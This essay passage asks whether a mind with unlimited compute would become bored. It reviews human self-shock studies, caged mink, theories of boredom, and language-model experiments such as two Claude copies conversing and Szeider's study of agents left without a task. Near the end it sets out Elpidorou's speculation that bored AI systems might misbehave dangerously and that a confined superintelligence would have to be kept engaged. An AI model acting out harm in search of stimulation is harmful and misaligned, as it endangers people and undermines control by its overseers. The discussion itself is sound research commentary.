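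A mind with unlimited compute and a complete map could compare every peak at once without exploring. It would need to explore only what it couldn't calculate. One reader of the post added that the landscape can change, as it did for the dinosaurs, so a mind that stops searching may not survive. So the objection holds in unknown or changing worlds, where even a paperclip maximizer would have to keep exploring. But it would explore only where it expected to find more paperclips, so it might test new alloys forever without ever reading a novel.

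### Goals that come from training

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and it doesn't show that goals stay independent of capacity in minds produced by training. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* points out that Bostrom's kind of argument shows only that logic and physics allow almost any combination of intelligence and motivation. *General purpose intelligence* defends a more practical claim, that if people can build an AI with human-level intelligence, they can build one with any goal. But training adjusts a single network rather than adding a goal to a finished mind, and the same adjustments can affect both what the network can do and what it tends to pursue.

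Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI rewarded for exploring early in its training might develop its own taste for information. They also allow that language models may have come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. They think that instead of being curious, a superintelligence would most likely just calculate when information would serve its goals, but they aren't certain. Bostrom mentions that a superintelligence could also start as a human brain copied into software. Such a mind might keep some human motives as it became more intelligent, so it might get bored as people do unless something altered it, as Peer's exoself altered him.

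Experiments from 2025 and 2026 offer only indirect evidence on this question, because people chose the models' tasks. Bailey and colleagues' theorem-writing model and the OpenAI model behind the October 2026 manuscripts both got better at what people had rewarded or asked for, and neither turned to something worthier. To find out what a capable model would pursue on its own, researchers would have to run one without giving it a task.

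## People, mink and language models with nothing to do

Researchers have run language models without giving them a task, and have left people and caged mink with very little to do. None of these minds had unlimited compute, but the people and the mink, at least, had more capacity than their surroundings could occupy. A mind with unlimited compute would be in the same position almost everywhere.

### Fifteen minutes alone with an electric shock

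*Just think* (2014), by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues, describes 11 studies of people alone with their thoughts. In most of them, students handed over their phones and pens and sat in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes, with instructions to entertain themselves by thinking. On average, they rated their enjoyment near the middle of a nine-point scale. In one study done at home, 15 participants who read, listened to music or browsed the web rated their enjoyment at 6.9, while 15 who only thought rated theirs at 3.2.

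In another study, each student first felt an electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid feeling it again. They then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that delivered the same shock. The researchers had told them that the aim was to enjoy thinking and that they did not have to press the button. Among the 42 students who had said they would pay to avoid the shock, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once. One man did it 190 times. Wilson's group concluded that many people prefer an electric shock to being alone with their thoughts.

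Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, interpret the same data differently. The middle of the enjoyment scale meant "somewhat enjoyable", so that is how the typical participant had found the experience. Most of the 42 students never pressed the shock button, and on average they had rated the shock as only slightly unpleasant. Of the 18 who shocked themselves, 14 gave curiosity as a reason and four mentioned boredom. Fox and colleagues add that people can prefer one activity without finding another unpleasant, just as they may like sex more than chocolate without disliking chocolate.

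Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *Would you fund this movie?*, replied that everyone had already felt the shock, so curiosity was an odd reason to want it again. One student had wondered whether it would hurt as much the second time. People also often invent reasons for what they have done. Between 32 and 54 per cent of participants, depending on the study, admitted breaking the rules, for instance by using their phones. Wilson and colleagues had expected people to enjoy thinking. They now believe that daydreams can be pleasant, but that it is hard to deliberately turn one's thoughts to something pleasant and keep them there.

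### Escape or curiosity

In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) tested whether people shock themselves to escape from thinking. They ran four experiments with 254 people and adjusted the shock so that each participant found it slightly painful.

| What participants could choose | People | Shocked themselves at least once |
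|---|---|---|
| A mild, familiar, strong or random shock | 70 | 89% |
| The same, after trying each one beforehand | 59 | 80% |
| A mild, familiar or strong shock, or a button that did nothing | 34 | 88% |
| The familiar shock only, with prompts to help some people think | 91 | 59% |

Most participants in the first three experiments gave themselves strong shocks as well as mild ones, even when one of the buttons was harmless, whereas somebody who wants to escape from thinking should choose the least painful distraction. In the fourth experiment, which lasted only six minutes, a screen reminded some people of pleasant topics they had chosen in advance, but this made no clear difference to how many pressed the button. In the two experiments that recorded the timing, people pressed most often in the first few minutes. Curiosity fits this better than boredom does, because each press leaves less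 to find out, while boredom should grow as time passes.

Curiosity could explain the fall from 89 to 80 per cent, since people who had already tried every shock had less to discover, but so could chance. Eder and colleagues' test appears to treat the 89 per cent as an exact figure. If we allow for chance in both groups, a fall at least this large would happen about one time in ten even if trying the shocks beforehand made no difference. Eder also told PsyPost (2022) that the experiments had not been a fair test of curiosity.

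Boredom makes people more likely to give themselves electric shocks. In one experiment, 69 people watched a monotonous, sad or neutral film. Those who saw the monotonous film gave themselves more shocks, and stronger ones, than the other groups, while sadness had no effect. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers pointed out that the participants had no other way to distract themselves. In a later experiment, students who had to type the same word for 15 minutes could play either birdsong or the scream of a pig. They mostly chose birdsong, but they played the scream more often than students who had something to write about. In *Eating and inflicting pain out of boredom*, people who watched a single film clip over and over ate more sweets and gave themselves more shocks. They seem to have wanted a break from the monotony, even an unpleasant one.

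The students in Wilson's bare room had plenty to think about, since anyone can do mathematics or plan a novel in an empty room, but they had trouble directing their thoughts. An endless subject doesn't help a mind that can't stay with it. Faster calculation alone might not solve that problem, because concentration also depends on how a mind controls its attention.

### Mink in bare cages

Mink can't explain why they do things, so in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, Meagher and Mason (2012) predicted how a bored mink would behave. They studied 29 mink, all about ten months old, on a research farm. For the previous seven months, 16 of them had lived in wire cages 75 centimetres long and 60 wide, each with a nest box. The other 13 had the same kind of cage plus a tunnel to a larger one with running water, shelves and toys, and the researchers added new objects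 every month.

An animal in a bare cage might be bored, but it might also be apathetic, or it might have lost the ability to enjoy things, which is a symptom of depression. These states should produce different levels of interest in new things:

| State | Unpleasant things | Neutral things | Pleasant things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apathy | low | low | low |
| Loss of pleasure | normal | low | low |
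| Boredom | high | high | high |

Meagher and Mason then presented the mink with ten things, for five minutes each. The unpleasant ones included puffs of air, the silhouette of an eagle and a glove like the ones their handlers wore. The neutral ones included a plastic bottle and a scented candle, and the pleasant ones included a moving toothbrush, which mink like to chase.

The mink from bare cages touched all three kinds of thing sooner than the other mink. They also spent more time looking at and touching them, although when the researchers analysed each kind separately, the difference was clear only for neutral things. They ate more treats too, but that result did not pass a stricter statistical test. Hunger doesn't explain their behaviour, because both groups ate the same share of their ordinary food. The two groups also showed similar signs of fear, and extra fear would have made the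 bare-cage mink slower to approach.

Apathetic mink would have been less interested than the others, so Meagher and Mason concluded that the bare-cage mink were bored. This is convincing if boredom means a stronger appetite for stimulation of any kind. Meagher and Mason acknowledge they can't be certain the mink felt as bored people do. Some of the things meant to be unpleasant may not have been very unpleasant. For example, the mink spent about three of the five minutes in contact with bobcat urine and hardly ever showed fear of it. The glove and the puffs of air did frighten many of them.

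Mink that spent more time lying awake tended to show more interest in the tests, while those that paced showed, if anything, less. Both results are tentative. If the first is right, an animal lying still with its eyes open may seem to want nothing when it would in fact investigate almost anything.

The experiment measured interest, not learning, but surroundings can affect learning too. In the 1940s the psychologist Donald Hebb took rats home as pets and found that they later did better in mazes than rats from laboratory cages. *Early-life enrichment in American mink (Neogale vison)* reports that enrichment reduces fear and aggression in mink and sometimes increases exploration. The increase in exploration seems to contradict Meagher and Mason, who found that mink in bare cages explored more. Both findings could be right, because deprivation may make an animal keener to explore while fear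 holds it back, and which of the two is stronger may vary from test to test.

*Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reports that enrichment appears to work better when it starts early in life than in adulthood. Rich surroundings may therefore help to build an animal's abilities as well as give it something to use them on. If this were true of minds in general, a mind in an empty environment could not keep its abilities intact until something interesting turned up.

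### What boredom is for

Psychologists disagree about why boredom exists, and their explanations have different implications for a mind with unlimited compute. One explanation is that boredom signals a rising opportunity cost, the value of whatever else one could be doing. Danckert and Elpidorou describe an experiment in which two groups of people sat with only their thoughts to entertain them, one of them in an empty room. The other group could see things to do, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle, but was told not to touch them. The second group was more bored, although its room was more interesting. Danckert and Elpidorou object to the opportunity cost explanation because effort and fatigue also signal opportunity costs, and because people who are easily bored often fail to do anything else.

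A person who spends an hour on a dull report gives up an hour of something better. Unlimited compute would remove most of this tradeoff from thinking, because a mind could read the report without giving up any other thought. It could also wait for the Busy Beaver machine Antihydra to stop while running every other search it cared about, one step of each in turn, so a calculation that never ended would not hold up the rest. The mind would still face tradeoffs in the physical world, since a telescope can point in only one direction at a time.

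Another explanation is that people get bored when they can't engage their attention, perhaps because a task is too easy or too confusing. It is often unclear whether poor attention causes boredom or results from it. With unlimited compute, no finite calculation would be too hard and many more would be too easy, so this kind of boredom might become more common if the mind needed a challenge to hold its attention.

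Elpidorou thinks boredom regulates engagement and pushes people towards new goals. In *Boredom as Cognitive Allostasis*, he compares it to the way bodies and thermostats control temperature. Bored people look for something else to do, much as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets too cold. This account doesn't depend on computing being scarce, so it would apply to a mind with unlimited compute as long as that mind had a desired level of engagement, which a paperclip maximizer does not.

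Living things also act before a problem arises, as people do when they take a book on a long train journey. A mind with unlimited compute might predict its own engagement so well that it always changed activity before it got bored. But if nothing engaging were left in its surroundings, it would only know sooner that it was going to get bored.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Anthropic's May 2025 report on its model Claude Opus 4 included an assessment of the model's welfare. In one test, researchers connected two copies of the model and let them talk without a set topic. The copies tended to discuss consciousness, then thank each other profusely, then turn to spiritual themes. Kyle Fish, who worked on the assessment, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the later stages contained Sanskrit terms, emojis and pages that were blank except for full stops. Even some conversations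 that began with hostility ended this way.

*‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* reports that about 100 per cent of open-ended conversations reach the spiritual stage. However, Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes Anthropic on a group of exceptions, which the models usually ended naturally after the philosophy and the thanks. The spiritual stage may therefore depend partly on a conversation continuing after the models have finished with its subject.

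Anthropic did not deliberately train the model to do this, but training could still produce it without boredom or any wish for enlightenment. Each copy's reply is the other copy's prompt, so a slight tendency can build up. If every reply were 10 per cent more effusive than the last, the conversation would be about 17 times as effusive after 30 replies. The interviewer in *Claude Finds God* (Bowman and Fish) also describes a feedback loop. Training had probably made the model warm and reflective, and the human writing it learned from includes a lot of mysticism. The model may describe the final state as joyful, but that doesn't show it was steering the conversation there.

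If anything, the conversations suggest that the models lacked a working boredom signal. Two people who had exchanged several pages of full stops would probably change the subject or leave. The two copies had stopped producing anything new, but nothing prompted them to do either.

### Language models with memory and free time

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave single models more to work with. He ran six models from four companies three times each. Every run had ten cycles. At the start of each cycle, the program restarted the model with a record of what it had written so far. The model could save notes and send messages to a human operator, who answered briefly. Szeider told each model that it had no external task and could "do what you want".

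In seven of the 18 runs, the models set themselves projects. In one, OpenAI's o3 reviewed what it knew about how ants find food, then invented a search method in which a repellent scent marks bad routes. It wrote a program to test the method and, because it couldn't run the program, found four bugs by tracing through the code. In four runs, the models experimented on themselves. In one of these, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its own next action, got it wrong and designed a better test. In the other seven, the models philosophised about their own nature.

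| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

All six were among the leading models of 2025, yet they used the same freedom very differently. Capacity alone therefore can't explain what they did, which fits the motivation claim. Szeider thinks the differences most likely come from training, and suggests that GPT-5 and o3 invented tasks when they had none because of a strong bias towards completing tasks.

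The models were not entirely free, however. The prompt described each one as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, which is a task. It also told the model that it existed in cycles and had lasting memories, which invites it to reflect on what sort of thing it is. For most of the models, the settings left little randomness in word choice, so it is less surprising that some of them did the same kind of thing three times.

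As a substitute for boredom, Szeider's program alerted a model when its reflections became too similar from one cycle to the next, and the model could then decide whether to change direction. Reflections rarely became that similar within ten cycles, so the runs were too short to show whether the models would eventually have got stuck and whether they would have noticed the repetition.

Asking the models how they feel is unlikely to settle the matter. Szeider had every model read the record of every run and rate the experience behind it from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). The same record could get a 1 from one model and a 9 from another. GPT-5 gave its own runs a 1, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave its own an average of 8.3.

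Later models seem to behave differently. *Model Welfare Assessment*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, lists less spiritual behaviour than in earlier Claude models, along with signs of greater wellbeing. If a more capable model drifts towards mysticism less often, capability alone doesn't explain why models drift that way when left alone. But training can change how a model talks about itself, which makes the signs of wellbeing harder to interpret.

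In its 2025 report, Anthropic also tested which tasks Claude Opus 4 preferred and found that it consistently avoided harmful ones. We would expect this, since Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests. A choice between tasks also reveals little about what a model would do if it had no task.

An experiment more like Meagher and Mason's would give some copies of a model monotonous work and others varied work, then offer them all the same mixture of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant activities. If the copies given monotonous work took up all three kinds more readily, the model would have something that worked like boredom, regardless of any text it produced about its feelings.

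### Elpidorou's case for machine boredom

Elpidorou argues that such a result should not surprise us. On his account, boredom is the function of alerting an agent that its situation is unsatisfactory and pushing it to change that situation. Any machine that performs this function is therefore bored, whatever it is made of. He also thinks that machines that learn by themselves will need this function, because without it they might watch the same thing forever or keep learning the same fact.

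His other premise is that bored machines could be dangerous. People have blamed boredom for setting forests on fire and stealing a tank, and he expects machines to misbehave too if they become bored.

The two premises are most plausible for different kinds of boredom. A self-directed learner does need some way to stop doing what no longer teaches it anything, but a calculation like a paperclip maximizer's would be enough, and so would a reward for learning. If Elpidorou counts these as boredom, machine boredom already exists in simple forms. It is then hard to see why it should lead to arson, since a machine that merely switches to a more useful activity has no distress to relieve. People's reactions to boredom also depend on what else they want. Some want excitement, and some people in Eder and colleagues' experiments wanted to know what a stronger shock felt like. A bored machine would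 be dangerous only if it wanted something dangerous, or didn't care what harm it did while looking for something new.

Elpidorou's thermostat comparison also doesn't settle whether a machine would feel bored, since a thermostat regulates temperature without feeling cold. He describes human boredom as a system of feelings, thoughts, desires and bodily changes, and a machine might have the regulating part without the rest.

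He adds that a superintelligence's need for engagement could grow quickly while its opportunities stayed the same, so people who confined one would also have to keep it engaged. With unlimited compute, it might solve any finite set of puzzles as soon as it received them. It could still do mathematics, but that would occupy it only if it found mathematics engaging.
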